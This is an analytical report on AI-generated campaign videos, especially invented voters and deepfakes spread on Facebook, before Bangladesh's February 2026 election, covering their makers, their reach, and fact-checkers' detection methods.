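# AI-generated disinformation before Bangladesh's February 2026 parliamentary election

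## The February 2026 election and what Prothom Alo reported

On 19 January 2026, 24 days before Bangladesh elected its 13th parliament, Prothom Alo, one of the country's leading newspapers, reported that campaign videos made with artificial intelligence (AI) were spreading on social media. Its article, *AI-generated videos spread disinformation online, authorities yet to act*, covered videos of ordinary voters who did not exist and of real politicians doing things they had never done. The main election law had banned deceptive AI content since late 2025, but the newspaper knew of no action against anyone.

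Prothom Alo reported fact-checks of three videos, all AI-generated. In one, a woman with a missing arm says that party leaders took her money for a disability allowance card and never delivered it. In another, a man in army uniform asks viewers to support a particular party. Those two videos each had roughly a million views by the evening of 18 January. The third shows Hasnat Abdullah and Sarjis Alam, leaders and parliamentary candidates of the National Citizen Party (NCP), dancing shirtless in lungis, the wrapped cloth that many Bangladeshi men wear.

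Prothom Alo also described other kinds of video without explaining how it had checked them. In some, women in bikinis say they will vote for an Islamist party. Others show members of religious minorities criticising one party and recommending another, or a monkey asking for votes. The monkey videos presumably deceived nobody. The bikini videos appear to endorse the party they name but actually embarrass it. Such videos are therefore hard to sort by party, because a call to vote for a party may come from its opponents.

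Officials could point to few results. The press office of the Chief Adviser, the head of Bangladesh's interim government, referred the reporters to the ministry for information and communication technology. Faiz Ahmad Taiyeb, who ran the ministry, said it had opened four email addresses and a hotline and was processing the complaints. A M M Nasir Uddin, head of the Election Commission, the constitutional body that runs the country's elections, had promised action under the law in a televised address in December. The commission discussed the problem with its field officials on 23 December, but Prothom Alo saw no effective measures afterwards. The army warned the public about AI-generated content on 14 January, but the video of the man in uniform was still online four days later. In early February, Prothom Alo's editorial *Online campaigning* complained that effective measures were still missing.

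Ehsanul Mahbub Jubair, head of publicity for the Islamist party Bangladesh Jamaat-e-Islami (Jamaat), told the newspaper that his party was the main target of AI attacks and had complained to the commission several times. He may have been right about the attacks, but his party also benefited from AI. European Union observers monitored social media during the campaign, and the EU Election Observation Mission's *Bangladesh 2026 Final Report* (2026) found that more than half of the AI-generated videos they identified promoted Jamaat.

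Prothom Alo wrote that nobody knew how many people had seen such videos or believed them, because no research existed. The Daily Star (2026), another Dhaka newspaper, has since filled part of the gap by documenting AI-generated content on Facebook between 14 December and 14 January, but a count of posts cannot show how many people believed them. Shamim Reza, a professor of journalism at Dhaka University, suggested to Prothom Alo that young people who rely on social platforms may be more open to influence, which is a reasonable guess.

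### The parties and the result

The election was the first since a mass uprising ended fifteen years of Awami League rule. In July 2024 students began protesting against public sector job quotas. The police responded violently, the protests grew, and Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina fell from power in August. An interim government of technocrats, civil society figures and student leaders took over, led by Nobel Peace Prize winner Muhammad Yunus. In May 2025 the government banned all Awami League activities under the Anti-Terrorism Act, and the Election Commission suspended the party's registration, which kept it off the ballot. That November a national tribunal sentenced Hasina to death in absentia for crimes against humanity.

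The excluded party called the commission "illegal" when the election date was announced (Corraya, 2025, *Bangladesh election set for 12 February*), and accounts associated with it urged a boycott. By election day, TikTok posts with its hashtags had drawn about 183 million views, according to the EU Election Observation Mission. So the supporters in at least one large online network had no seats to win and a strong reason to discredit the vote.

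Two alliances competed to fill the gap left by the Awami League. The Bangladesh Nationalist Party (BNP), the Awami League's old rival, led one. It had boycotted the elections of 2014 and 2024, and its chairman, Tarique Rahman, had recently returned home after 17 years in exile. Jamaat, which had no valid registration from 2013 to 2025, led the other, an alliance of 11 parties that included the NCP, the party founded by leaders of the 2024 uprising.

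The NCP was an odd partner for an Islamist party. *Bangladesh election reveals a transformed political landscape* (2026), a comment from the London policy institute Chatham House, treats the pact as a strategic compromise. NCP leaders made it after the murder of Sharif Osman Hadi, a student leader and independent candidate, which they took as a sign that standing alone was dangerous. Some founding members of the NCP resigned in protest at Jamaat's past and its position on women.

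A gunman shot Hadi on 12 December 2025, and his death set off protests that turned violent. On 18 December attackers set fire to the premises of Prothom Alo and The Daily Star, endangering the lives of at least 29 journalists. The EU observers blamed online disinformation and hate speech. Prothom Alo published its January report a month after the attack.

Only about two months separated the announcement of the election schedule from the vote. *National election, referendum on Feb 12, 2026* (2025), from the state news agency BSS, dates the announcement to the evening of 11 December 2025. (Prothom Alo gives 12 December for the commissioner's address, which is probably an error about the same speech.) The commission allotted symbols to candidates on 21 January, the official campaign ran from 22 January to 10 February, and voting took place on 12 February, together with a referendum on constitutional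 reform.

The BNP's election symbol is a sheaf of paddy and Jamaat's is a pair of scales. Both were familiar long before the formal allotment, so a speaker in a video can ask for votes without naming a party. A 2025 change in the law stopped allied parties from using each other's symbols, so a call to vote for the scales supports Jamaat but, strictly speaking, not an NCP candidate.

When Prothom Alo published its report, no one was supposed to be asking for votes for any symbol. Md Abdul Alim, an election expert and former member of the country's electoral reform commission, told the newspaper that the law was unclear on whether this rule covered online campaigning before symbols were allotted. The EU observers were less doubtful, writing that the law prohibited early campaigning and that the major contestants all ignored the ban, both online and in the streets.

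The BNP won easily, with 208 of the 300 directly elected seats, according to the results table in the EU report. Jamaat won 68 seats, the NCP 6, independents 7, Bangladesh Khelafat Majlis 2, and five other parties one each. That accounts for 296 seats; in one of the remaining constituencies, the vote had been postponed because a candidate died. The BNP received 50.2 per cent of the valid votes and Jamaat 31.6 per cent. First-past-the-post voting, in which the leading candidate in each constituency takes the seat, turned that lead into a two-thirds majority.

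Chatham House had cited a pre-election survey that showed a tight race between the BNP and Jamaat, but the national result was not close. In about a fifth of constituencies, however, the winner finished less than five percentage points ahead, and in nine of those the margin was less than one point. If false videos changed any results, they most likely did so in these close races.

### Internet access and the size of Facebook

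According to Chatham House, 44 per cent of the more than 127 million registered voters were between 18 and 37. The EU observers called social media the decisive channel for reaching young voters, though they monitored posts and did not measure their effect on votes. The parties acted as if social media were decisive. Global Voices' *The social media battlefield* puts Tarique Rahman's Facebook following at 5.6 million, Jamaat leader Shafiqur Rahman's at 2.3 million and NCP leader Nahid Islam's at 1.2 million.

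About half the country is offline. An official survey covered in The Financial Express' *Deep digital divide persists across Bangladesh* (2026) found that 53.4 per cent of people use the internet, with 75.7 per cent online in urban areas and 43.6 per cent in rural ones. The EU observers gave a lower rural figure of 36.5 per cent. Prothom Alo quoted the telecommunications regulator's much higher national figure of 129.9 million users, which would be nearly three quarters of the population. The regulator includes anyone who has been online in the past 90 days, and its total may well count connections more than people, since Bangladesh has more active mobile connections than inhabitants.

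People who don't use the internet themselves can still see a video on a relative's phone. The Daily Star's *Half of Bangladeshis still offline despite rapid digital expansion* reports that 72.4 per cent of all households and 69 per cent of rural households own a smartphone. Figures for individual internet use therefore probably understate how many people in a village a popular video can reach, though nobody has measured by how much.

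Journalists and fact-checkers often say that digital literacy in Bangladesh is very low, with more confidence than the evidence supports. The EU observers relied on a December 2020 study by the BRAC Institute of Governance and Development, which found that 82 per cent of the rural population had few or no digital skills. The newer official survey found that 84.4 per cent of internet users can copy and paste, but only a small share can manage harder tasks such as transferring files. Copying and pasting has little to do with recognising a fabricated video, and a person with weak technical skills may be harder to fool than someone who edits video every day.

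Prothom Alo put the number of Facebook users at "over 45 million", citing the website Hashmeta, while the EU report put it at more than 73 million. The difference of about 28 million people would be larger than the whole Jamaat vote, so the origin of each figure matters.

The lower figure comes from a marketing agency's blog. *Social Media Landscape Bangladesh* (Ngu, 2025) gives 45 to 47 million Facebook users out of 52 million people on social media, and cites no source for either number. The Daily Star's *Social media use in Bangladesh grows by 22.3% in 2024; Facebook leads* reported nearly the same total, 52.9 million social media identities in early 2024, citing the data publisher DataReportal. The blog post, dated December 2025, most likely repeats numbers that were almost two years old.

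The higher figure matches the advertising data that Facebook's owner, Meta, makes available to marketers. *Facebook users in Bangladesh* (2025), by the social media analytics company NapoleonCat, estimates that there were 72.6 million users in November 2025, counting people who open their account at least once a month and whom advertisers can reach. NapoleonCat's *Social media users in Bangladesh* (2025) gives a figure of 73.4 million for December, or 40.6 per cent of the population.

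The higher figure, 73 million Facebook users, is the better one because it is recent and has a stated method, but it is still uncertain. Global Voices, drawing on a 2026 survey of the country's digital use, reports only 64 million people on all social media, fewer than NapoleonCat counts on Facebook alone. Fake accounts add to the uncertainty. The EU observers say the big party rallies each drew more than 40 million live viewers on Facebook. If the country had 45 million users, nearly all of them would have been watching. Even with 73 million users, the rally figure looks like a count of views, which includes repeat visits and viewers abroad.

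For a single video, the choice of figure makes little difference. A million views represents at most 2.2 per cent of 45 million users, or 1.4 per cent of 73 million, and less if some people watched more than once.

### Kinds of fake

Disinformation is false or misleading content that people spread in order to deceive. When someone passes on the same content in good faith, it is misinformation. For example, after the attack on Hadi, a photograph circulated of a man named Kayem sitting with the alleged shooter. The fact-checking organisation FactWatch found that the picture was AI-generated, according to Global Voices' *How artificial intelligence and synthetic reality shaped Bangladesh’s 2026 election* (2026). Whoever made it must have known it was false, but many people probably shared it in good faith. The definition is hard to apply because it depends on intent, and fact-checkers can usually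 find the accounts that spread a fake but cannot investigate who is behind them. Miraj Ahmed Chowdhury, who runs the research organisation Digitally Right, made this point in Prothom Alo's *Deepfake and cheapfake fears in elections, 10 tactics used more*.

A deepfake is a video, image or recording, made or altered with AI, that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. Abdul Alim asked Prothom Alo's reporters to imagine an AI video in which a candidate appears to withdraw from the election. A video like this had already circulated in Bangladesh on 7 January 2024, polling day in the previous election. In it, Abdullah Nahid Nigar, an independent candidate in the Gaibandha-1 constituency, appeared to withdraw. In *Fake News of Candidate withdrawing from election circulated on Facebook*, Raso found for the fact-checking organisation Dismislab that the video was made with AI.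 Prothom Alo reported that it confused many voters.

Bangladeshi newspapers often call any realistic AI fabrication a deepfake. A separate term, "invented voter", is useful for a nonexistent person generated by AI and presented as an ordinary citizen endorsing or attacking a party. A candidate can deny a deepfake within the hour, but no real person exists to deny an invented voter's statements.

Cheapfakes can be made with ordinary editing tools, without generative AI. Before the vote, Chatham House noted a surge of short clips that took politicians' remarks on religion out of context to provoke outrage. Another common method is to forge photocards, the graphics with a logo, photograph and quotation that Bangladeshi news outlets post on Facebook in great numbers. A forger needs only to copy the layout and change the words. Prothom Alo counted at least seven political leaders and other prominent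 figures who had cited fake photocards on television talk shows.

Some forgers imitate a whole news outlet by running a pseudo-media page, an anonymous social media page that copies the look of a news organisation. One example is Uttarbanga Television, the Facebook page that posted the video of the woman with one arm. The EU observers found that the most engaging content in the campaign came from accounts of this type, in the form of cards styled as breaking news.

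## The first invented voters, June 2025

AI-generated street interviews with invented voters began to appear on Bangladeshi Facebook in mid-June 2025, eight months before the election and before its date had been set. Toma (2025) describes two of them in *GenAI Storms Bangladesh’s Pre-Election Campaigns*, an investigation for Dismislab. Software generated the people, their voices and the streets in both. In the first, a typical example, an interviewer asks a woman returning from the market who she will vote for, and she says Jamaat. The vermilion in the parting of her hair marks her as a married Hindu woman, an unlikely supporter of an Islamist party. In the other, a tired, elderly rickshaw puller says he will vote for the scales because he wants justice and fairness.

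### How such a clip is made

The software was mostly Veo 3, a video generator that Google introduced on 20 May 2025. It generates picture, speech and background noise together. Competing tools such as OpenAI's Sora could already produce realistic pictures but not sound, according to TechRadar's *Google's Veo 3 marks the end of AI video's 'silent era'* (2025). Anyone who wanted a character to speak had to add the voice separately and match the lips to it. Earlier AI videos also tended to be recognisable by their warped faces, distorted movement and awkward speech. Toma found Veo 3's faces and backgrounds convincing and its voices still slightly mechanical, though no longer enough to alert a viewer.

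Making a clip takes little skill. The maker types a prompt describing the street, the woman and her clothes, the interviewer's question and the answer she should give. Veo 3 turns this into a short video with sound. Most of the Bangladeshi clips last eight seconds, and longer films are made by joining several clips together. Google also offered a companion tool, Flow, that keeps characters and scenes consistent, according to McKay's *Google Announces Veo 3, Imagen 4, and Next-Gen AI Media Tools*. Someone then adds the name or logo of a Facebook page and uploads the video. Google puts a watermark that viewers can't see in everything Veo 3 generates.

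The makers probably settled on street interviews because eight seconds is too short for a speech but long enough for a question and a one-sentence answer, and because viewers don't expect to learn the name of a person interviewed on the street.

At its launch, Veo 3 was available only to business customers and to American subscribers on Google's top plan, according to The Decoder's *Google shows AI filmmaking tool, XR glasses and launches $250 Gemini subscription* (2025). Party supporters in Bangladesh were using it about four weeks later. Toma does not explain how they got access, but the evidence that they used it is good. Many of the clips carried the watermark of a page called "Jamaat Shibir Supporters" (Shibir is Jamaat's student wing), whose operators told Dismislab that they used Veo 3. For clips from other sources, Toma relied on technical signs such as the fixed eight-second length,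 the joins between segments and the rhythm of the voices. BSS's *Rumors being spread against political parties through AI made videos* (2025) reported on 28 June that FactWatch had examined the videos separately and also identified Veo 3, along with text-to-speech software.

### Seventy videos from one Facebook feed

Toma recorded every AI-generated campaign video that appeared in her Facebook feed between 18 and 28 June. After removing repeats, she had 70 videos, with more than 23 million views and about one million reactions in total. None had an AI label, although Meta's rules required one. She assigned each video to a party by its language, watermark and symbols, or by the profile of the page that posted it.

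The average of 328,000 views per video is a poor guide to how many views a typical video received. Toma singles out three clips with 3.5 million, 1.9 million and 1.2 million views. If all three belong to the 70, they account for more than a quarter of the total views.

A person's feed is also far from a random sample. Facebook's ranking software selects posts that a user is likely to watch, so a researcher who keeps stopping at AI campaign videos will probably get more of them. Popular posts are also more likely to reach her, which pushes up the average view count. And she could count only the fakes she recognised. The sample does establish that at least 70 such videos circulated within eleven days, that they supported several parties, and that some drew very large audiences without a label. It cannot show how many there were altogether, what share each party's supporters produced, or how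 many people watched. One feed received more than six new clips a day, so much of the 23 million views may have come from the same people watching several of the videos.

Counts of AI-generated content depend heavily on how researchers collect their material. *AI-Generated Online Content Targeting Political Parties, Government, and Security Forces* (2025), a study by BanglaFact, the fact-checking team of the Press Institute of Bangladesh, covered 71 AI-generated items from July to September. Of the items about political parties, 68 per cent concerned the Awami League, nearly all of them favourable to it, and only 9 per cent concerned Jamaat. Awami League supporters may have become the main source of such content over the summer, but the selection of items could also explain the result. The team chose items it considered likely to have influence and found them mainly in published fact-checks.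 Fact-checkers look for false claims, and a clip of a fruit seller saying he likes Jamaat contains little they can refute. A study based on their reports will therefore tend to miss the kind of clips that filled Toma's feed.

Fact-checks are better evidence for the general move to video. Dismislab's *AI-generated videos burst into political campaign amid surge in election misinformation* (Das, 2025) examined 1,361 reports that eight fact-checking websites published between April and June. Among the misinformation in those reports, AI-generated videos outnumbered AI-generated images for the first time. The change coincided with the release of Veo 3, though quarterly figures can't show how much of it the new tool caused.

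### From Jamaat's supporters to everyone else's

Jamaat's supporters appear to have been the first to use invented voters, and theirs covered the widest range of people. They included day labourers, professionals, first-time voters and Hindu women, all declaring support for the party. One man wears a Mujib coat, a garment associated with the Awami League, and says he has seen enough of the other parties. Toma sees the campaign as an attempt to make a conservative Islamist party look acceptable to every part of society. When The Daily Star examined the winter campaign, the largest share of pro-Jamaat AI videos still showed supposed Hindus, rickshaw pullers and other working people supporting the party.

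Many of the June clips attacked the BNP, Jamaat's former ally. In the one with 3.5 million views, a woman says people want to see the BNP fall before it has even come to power. A page called Hikma 24 News posted and later deleted it. Another clip accuses the BNP of more than 150 murders, but Dismislab found no credible evidence for this claim.

BNP supporters responded a couple of days later. One of their invented young voters asks how people who did not want the country's independence could protect its freedom, a reference to Jamaat's opposition to the 1971 war of liberation from Pakistan. Another character, in swimwear, warns sarcastically that a vote for Jamaat would leave the country "stripped bare". The bikini videos that Prothom Alo described the following January made much the same joke.

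Supporters of the smaller parties followed. A Facebook user named Mamun Abdullah promoted the NCP and attacked both of its larger rivals, and one of his videos reached 1.9 million views. Supporters of Islami Andolon Bangladesh, another Islamist party, had their characters call for Islamic government and advertise a rally on 28 June. Invented voters on the Awami League side called for a boycott because the party's boat symbol would be missing from the ballot. One of them, however, promised to vote for the BNP's sheaf of paddy, and never for a party that opposed the Liberation War. There were also videos for individual politicians, including at least ten Jamaat leaders whom the clips presented as possible candidates.

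Within days, supporters were also downloading and reposting clips that their rivals had made. Pages friendly to the Awami League republished attacks on the BNP and Jamaat from other camps. A satire about BNP members extorting money appeared on Abdullah's pro-NCP profile before Jamaat supporters posted it. A clip's presence on a party's page is therefore weak evidence of who made it. The reposting probably also favoured attacks over endorsements, because all of the BNP's opponents could use a clip that mocked it, while only Jamaat could use praise for Jamaat.

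### Who was behind the Jamaat clips

Jamaat's publicity chief, Ehsanul Mahbub Jubair, told Dismislab that the party had seen the videos but that they were not part of an organised campaign. He believed supporters and "local media cells" had made them. The people running "Jamaat Shibir Supporters" agreed that party activists had acted on their own, and Toma knew of no official party page that had endorsed the clips.

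Other evidence suggests the party was closer to the clips. Several accounts tied to senior Jamaat figures shared them. The page of Ishaq Khondoker, a member of the party's central consultative council who expected to stand for parliament in Noakhali-4, shared more than one. Sharing a video doesn't prove that the party ordered it, and a campaign that costs so little hardly needs orders from the leadership. But "local media cells" sounds like a part of the party, and Jubair did not condemn the videos. He said that Jamaat planned to make its own use of AI official and would say more once its manifesto was ready. Seven months later he complained to Prothom Alo that Jamaat was the main target of AI attacks.

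### Softfakes: is friendly content more dangerous?

Most public worry about AI in elections concerns hostile deepfakes of politicians, like the one that appeared to show a candidate withdrawing on polling day in 2024. In a 2024 column for *Nature*, Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the organisation Humane Intelligence, used the word "softfake" for images, video or audio doctored to make a candidate more appealing, often by the candidate's own campaign team. Invented voters fit this definition only loosely, because they don't alter the candidate's image and may have no link to a campaign. When Dismislab sent Chowdhury some of the June clips, she replied that they occupied a middle ground and that she thought they were more dangerous than the deepfakes people usually imagine, "because we're often less on guard".

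The reasoning is plausible. When a well-known politician appears to say something outrageous, the clip conflicts with what viewers know about him, but they have no prior knowledge of an invented rickshaw puller who says he likes Jamaat. Fact-checkers can show that he doesn't exist, but they can't refute his opinion. Tropa Majumdar, an academic who runs an advertising agency, told Toma that the videos were unethical because they imply support from people who don't exist.

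Research backs the first step of the argument, that viewers have trouble recognising such videos. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 36 short clips, half of them real, to 87 people without professional experience of AI or video production. The participants judged clips that Veo 3 had generated from text to be real 57 per cent of the time, not much below the 64 per cent for genuine footage. They knew that they were looking for fakes, so someone scrolling through Facebook would presumably do worse. But the clips had no sound, which removed the mechanical voice as a clue, and they showed landscapes, historical scenes and film scenes instead of street interviews.

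Evidence from Bangladesh is thinner. Dismislab read the comments under a December 2025 video of an elderly woman endorsing Jamaat and concluded that many viewers believed she was real, according to the Daily Dhaka Times' *Investigation uncovers AI generated political endorsements*. But only a minority of viewers comment, and some of the commenting accounts may also be fake.

The second step, from "less on guard" to "more dangerous", is weaker because being on guard offers little protection. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) summarises an experiment by Michael Hameleers and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. Some participants watched a deepfake of a politician voicing extreme views that contradicted what the politician stood for. They found the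 videos much less believable than genuine ones, but their opinion of the politician still fell. A fact-check made them believe the video even less but did not repair the damage. Most of the effect had faded by the end of the week, but a video that appears two days before a vote leaves less time for that to happen.

The closest test of the friendly kind comes from South Africa. Groups campaigning for the independence of the Western Cape, a cause with mostly white supporters, had used AI to create non-white supporters. In *Synthetic Diversity*, Wack and Parry (2025) rebuilt one of these advertisements with a white, black or "coloured" speaker (an official ethnic category in South Africa) reading the same text. They analysed answers from 875 residents of the province, including a control group that saw no video. Participants said how warmly they felt towards the movement and guessed how many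 of every 100 residents would vote for it.

The effects were small. Across white and black participants together, a black speaker had no statistically significant advantage over a white one. Black participants who saw the black speaker estimated that the movement had more support than did black participants who saw another speaker. They also felt slightly warmer towards it themselves, but that difference could easily be chance. Because the study made several comparisons, its one clear result, the higher estimates of support, might be chance as well. If it is real, it suggests that an invented supporter changes people's beliefs about what others want more readily than what they want themselves. Jamaat's supporters seem to have been aiming for that effect with their invented Hindu women and rickshaw pullers.

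The South African experiment does not settle Chowdhury's claim, though. Wack and Parry told participants beforehand that they would see political advertisements, and on average the participants thought it fairly likely that AI had made the video. Because they were on guard, their answers cannot show how unsuspecting viewers would react.

Pawelec et al. object to the word "softfake" because calling such material soft is unjustified, given its potential to deceive, and may make the public and politicians indifferent to it. The word is also inaccurate for much of the Bangladeshi material. The most-viewed clip that Toma describes was an attack on the BNP, and so was the false claim about 150 murders. An invented voter can deliver a hostile message without arousing suspicion, a combination that neither the Amsterdam nor the South African experiment tested.

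In Dhaka Tribune's *AI-generated videos stir political storm ahead of Bangladesh elections* (2025), Qadaruddin Shishir, a leading Bangladeshi fact-checker, proposed allowing positive AI videos that carry a disclaimer and banning negative ones. Such a rule would require someone to classify each video as positive or negative. The disclaimer may also have less effect than he hoped. In the South African experiment, half of the videos carried a note saying that AI had helped to make them, and the note made no significant difference to participants' answers.

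## Uttarbanga Television, the page with the most-watched invented voters

The Facebook page Uttarbanga Television posted at least 35 AI-generated or AI-edited videos of supposed voters in about a month. By January 2026, its clip of an invented fruit seller had passed eight million views, compared with 3.5 million for the most-viewed clip that Toma described in June. Dismislab investigated the page in January. *They look like voters. They're AI* (Rabbi, 2026) reports its findings in The Daily Star, and Jago News' *Humans who never lived now shape public opinion in Bangladesh's politics* adds some details.

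The page began on 30 October 2021 as Human Help. Its operators renamed it Help Mission the same day, Hum Bolo on 30 December and Uttorbongo Television on 7 July 2022. (Uttarbanga and Uttorbongo are two spellings of the Bangla word for North Bengal.) Early on, it carried charity appeals and motivational posts. The television name predates the campaign by more than three years, so nobody chose it for this election, but it suited the purpose. A page with an old creation date and existing followers also looks more established than a new one.

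Facebook's public information about the page listed seven administrators, all in Bangladesh. There may have been fewer than seven people, since one person can use several accounts, and the listing doesn't show whether the same people had run the page since 2021.

Summaries of Dismislab's work differ by three days on when the AI campaign began, but the better date for the first video is 15 December 2025, four days after the election schedule was announced. Rabbi writes that the AI political videos started that day, yet he dates one of them to 12 December. In it, an elderly woman says she will vote for Jamaat and not for the Awami League's boat. Jago News describes what seems to be the same woman and calls her clip the page's first AI political video, uploaded on 15 December. Rabbi also dates the schedule announcement to 12 December, a day late, so he may have attached that date to the wrong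 event. By the morning after the first video, the page had added four more invented voters, each with a different age, background and dialect.

The page posted about one video a day. *Onslaught of AI content aims to sway voters* (Bubun and Ayon, 2026), the Daily Star study of AI content between 14 December and 14 January, recorded only 14 of the page's videos, but these drew 64 per cent of all engagement in its sample. Bubun and Ayon warned that their collection was incomplete. Dismislab counted 35 videos over nearly the same weeks, so the Daily Star study probably recorded fewer than half of the page's AI clips.

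The page had more than 90,000 followers when Dismislab investigated and 106,000 by the evening of 18 January. Dismislab's findings include a clip from 10 January, so the page probably gained thousands of followers in about a week. Eight million views is about 75 times the page's following, so most viewers must have come across the fruit seller through other people's shares or Facebook's recommendations. They saw one man talking in the street and had no reason to look at the rest of the page, where dozens of strangers gave the same advice. Fahmidul Haque, a Bangladeshi media researcher, told Dismislab that someone who sees only one such clip may be confused, and that this confusion can influence their vote.

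### The fruit seller and the other characters

In the 28-second clip, the fruit seller stands beside his cart on a busy street and criticises the BNP. When Dismislab recorded the figures, the video had hundreds of thousands of reactions and tens of thousands of shares, and commenters were praising his wisdom. If the maker used Veo 3, the video needed at least four eight-second segments, each showing the same man and cart. Eight million views would represent at most about one in nine of Bangladesh's 73 million Facebook users.

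Small traders were popular characters on the pro-Jamaat pages. On 13 January a page called Haque Television posted a different fruit seller, who said the BNP planned to steal votes as the Awami League had done. *Unlabeled AI-generated media floods election campaigns as platforms fail to enforce rules*, a later Dismislab investigation by Islam and Abrar, describes an invented shopkeeper who complains that BNP men eat at his shop without paying and threaten to close it. The choice of characters makes sense because the main charge against the BNP was extortion, and shopkeepers and street sellers are the people extortionists would rob, so each clip provides an apparent victim as well as an accusation.

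Another Uttarbanga Television post shows an elephant handler calling the BNP the "real extortionist", according to Dawn's *Bangladesh election* (2026), a reprint of another Daily Star investigation. Elephant handlers in Bangladesh are notorious for demanding money from shopkeepers and drivers, which is presumably the joke behind the word "real".

Shortly before Tarique Rahman returned from London, the page posted a video mocking him that drew millions of views. In the comments, some viewers condemned him, while others wrote that the video looked AI-generated. Another clip claimed that BNP insiders were plotting against the party's own supporters. The page also published endorsements, including one from a supposed Hindu voter, but its most successful video was an attack, as in June.

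### The woman with one arm

On 10 January the page posted the video of the woman with one arm, with which Prothom Alo later opened its report. The party leaders she accuses over the disability allowance card are from the BNP, and she says they threatened her when she asked for her money back. She will no longer vote for them, she says, and she names the party she now prefers. (Prothom Alo left out the names of both parties.)

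By about 5.45 pm on 18 January the video had nearly one million views, 55,000 reactions, more than 1,200 comments and more than 21,000 shares. Jago News reported over 800,000 views for what appears to be the same clip, probably counted a few days earlier. Commenters blessed the woman and prayed for her.

Viewers shared the video about 17 times for every comment they left. Shares matter more than comments for a clip like this because they put it in front of the sharer's friends with an implied recommendation. But a share doesn't prove belief, since some people share a video to mock it or to warn others, and the totals don't separate them from those who felt sorry for her.

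The woman closely resembles Rikta, a garment worker who lost an arm in the April 2013 collapse of Rana Plaza, which killed more than 1,100 people. The building, in Savar, near Dhaka, housed several clothing factories. The Dissent, a digital investigative outlet, checked the video and concluded that it was AI-generated and appeared to use Rikta's image for the speaker. The newspaper Prothom Alo also checked the video and found that it was AI-generated, but noted only that the speaker resembled Rikta.

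The Dissent's explanation is technically simple, since many video generators can animate a person from a photograph and add speech. The maker would have needed only one picture of Rikta. This is also likelier than the maker using a written description, because a woman generated that way could have one arm but would be very unlikely to also have the face of a particular Rana Plaza survivor. The likeness could still be mistaken, and the best proof would be an original photograph with the same pose and clothing.

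If the maker did use Rikta's picture, the clip is a deepfake. But it doesn't name her and few viewers would recognise her, so it persuades in the same way as a clip of an invented voter. The difference matters most to Rikta, because neighbours who know her face could believe that, during a tense campaign, she publicly accused BNP leaders of taking a bribe, although she can deny the statement, unlike the fruit seller.

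Makers of political fakes elsewhere have also used the misfortunes of real people. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, examined Facebook posts that used genuine photographs of an American boy with leukaemia, who had since died. Someone had used AI to add the politician Nigel Farage beside the boy in one of the photographs.

The fact-check shows that the woman in the video never gave any testimony, but it doesn't settle whether any local BNP official has taken money for an allowance card. Viewers who already believed that party men take bribes could go on believing it without her. That probably limits the good a fact-check can do, even when it reaches the people who saw the video.

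### How fact-checkers reached their verdicts

Dismislab used three kinds of evidence: faults a careful viewer can see, an invisible watermark, and scores from automatic detectors. They differ considerably in strength, and for all three a positive result is much more informative than a negative one.

Many of the visible faults are in the faces. The elderly woman in the first video never blinks, and the folds between her nose and mouth smooth out mid-sentence. In other clips the skin looks too smooth, fingers bend unnaturally, or the lips move slightly before or after the words. Faults in the background showed that the fruit seller was AI-generated. A three-wheeled autorickshaw behind him changes into a physically impossible shape, a rickshaw puller's face dissolves, and a signboard has marks that look like Bangla script but spell nothing.

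The background faults are the stronger evidence. Real vehicles do not change shape, and shopkeepers do not put up signs with meaningless letters. Video generators produce such signs because they imitate the look of writing without necessarily forming words. Nonsense lettering is therefore close to proof that AI made or altered that part of the picture. It does not quite prove that the speaker is invented, because an editor could place a filmed person in front of a generated street.

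Facial faults have more innocent explanations. Beauty filters smooth the skin, heavy compression blurs wrinkles, and a badly synchronised soundtrack puts the lips out of time with the words. People blink perhaps 15 times a minute, so a real person can occasionally go eight seconds, the length of a shot, without blinking. Several of these signs in the same clip are good evidence that it is AI-generated, but one alone is not enough.

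Islam and Abrar also looked at the editing of two January clips from other sources, one for each main party. In both, the scene always cuts within eight seconds, which again points to Veo 3. Such cuts are a useful warning sign, but editors cut real interviews too, and a maker who knows about the sign can trim the segments to different lengths.

A clip with no visible faults may still be fake. For example, a close-up against a bare wall has no lettering or traffic for the generator to get wrong. Better generators also make fewer mistakes, so any published list of telltale signs goes out of date. A viewer who has learned the list may then trust a good fake more than before.

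Google puts an invisible watermark called SynthID in Veo 3's videos and in the output of its other AI tools. Dismislab uploaded clips to Google's detector, which found the watermark and indicated that AI had created or edited both the audio and the video. This result is consistent with the visible faults in the fruit seller's clip. The watermark's presence in both audio and video is also consistent with Veo 3.

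A positive SynthID result is strong evidence that a Google AI tool produced or changed the material. It does not identify who used the tool or show whether the speaker's claims are true. Because the result covers material "created or edited" with Google AI, a real recording that someone has retouched with a Google tool could also carry the watermark, so the checker still has to work out what the AI did. In the video of the woman with one arm, for example, a watermark would fit either a wholly invented speaker or an animated photograph of Rikta.

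A negative SynthID result proves very little, because a film made with another company's generator wouldn't be expected to carry Google's watermark. Heavy editing or repeated copying may also damage a watermark. A check that relied on SynthID alone would miss more fakes as their makers learned to avoid it by using other tools.

The third method was DeepFake-O-Meter, a free platform from the University at Buffalo in the United States. It runs a file through several detection programs that each look for statistical traces of AI generation and return a probability. Dismislab cited its results for Uttarbanga Television's clips, and Bubun and Ayon used it on all 97 items in their sample, including the 14 from this page. They report that 91 items scored between 88 and 99 per cent and four between 73 and 79 per cent. One image scored 31 per cent, but they kept it because they could see that it was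 synthetic. These counts add up to 96, so one item is unaccounted for.

These scores are weaker evidence than they seem. Bubun and Ayon describe no test of the tool on genuine Bangladeshi videos, so it is unclear how often it would give a high score to a real fruit seller filmed on a cheap phone. They also treated high scores as confirmation but overruled the lowest one. They were probably right about that image, but using the scores this way meant that a low score would rarely change their judgement.

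A score of 95 per cent also doesn't mean that a clip has a 95 per cent chance of being fake, because that chance depends on how many of the clips tested are fake. Suppose a detector flags 95 of every 100 AI videos and wrongly flags 5 of every 100 real ones. If 50 of 1,000 videos are AI-generated, it will flag about 48 fakes and 48 real videos, so half its flags will be wrong. If 500 are AI-generated, it will flag 475 fakes and only 25 real videos. A platform that scanned every upload would be in the first situation, while fact-checkers are closer to the second because they test clips that already look suspicious.

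A low score does not prove that an item is genuine, as the image that scored 31 per cent shows. Detectors are trained on earlier fakes and may fail on the output of a new generator, or on a file that Facebook has compressed several times.

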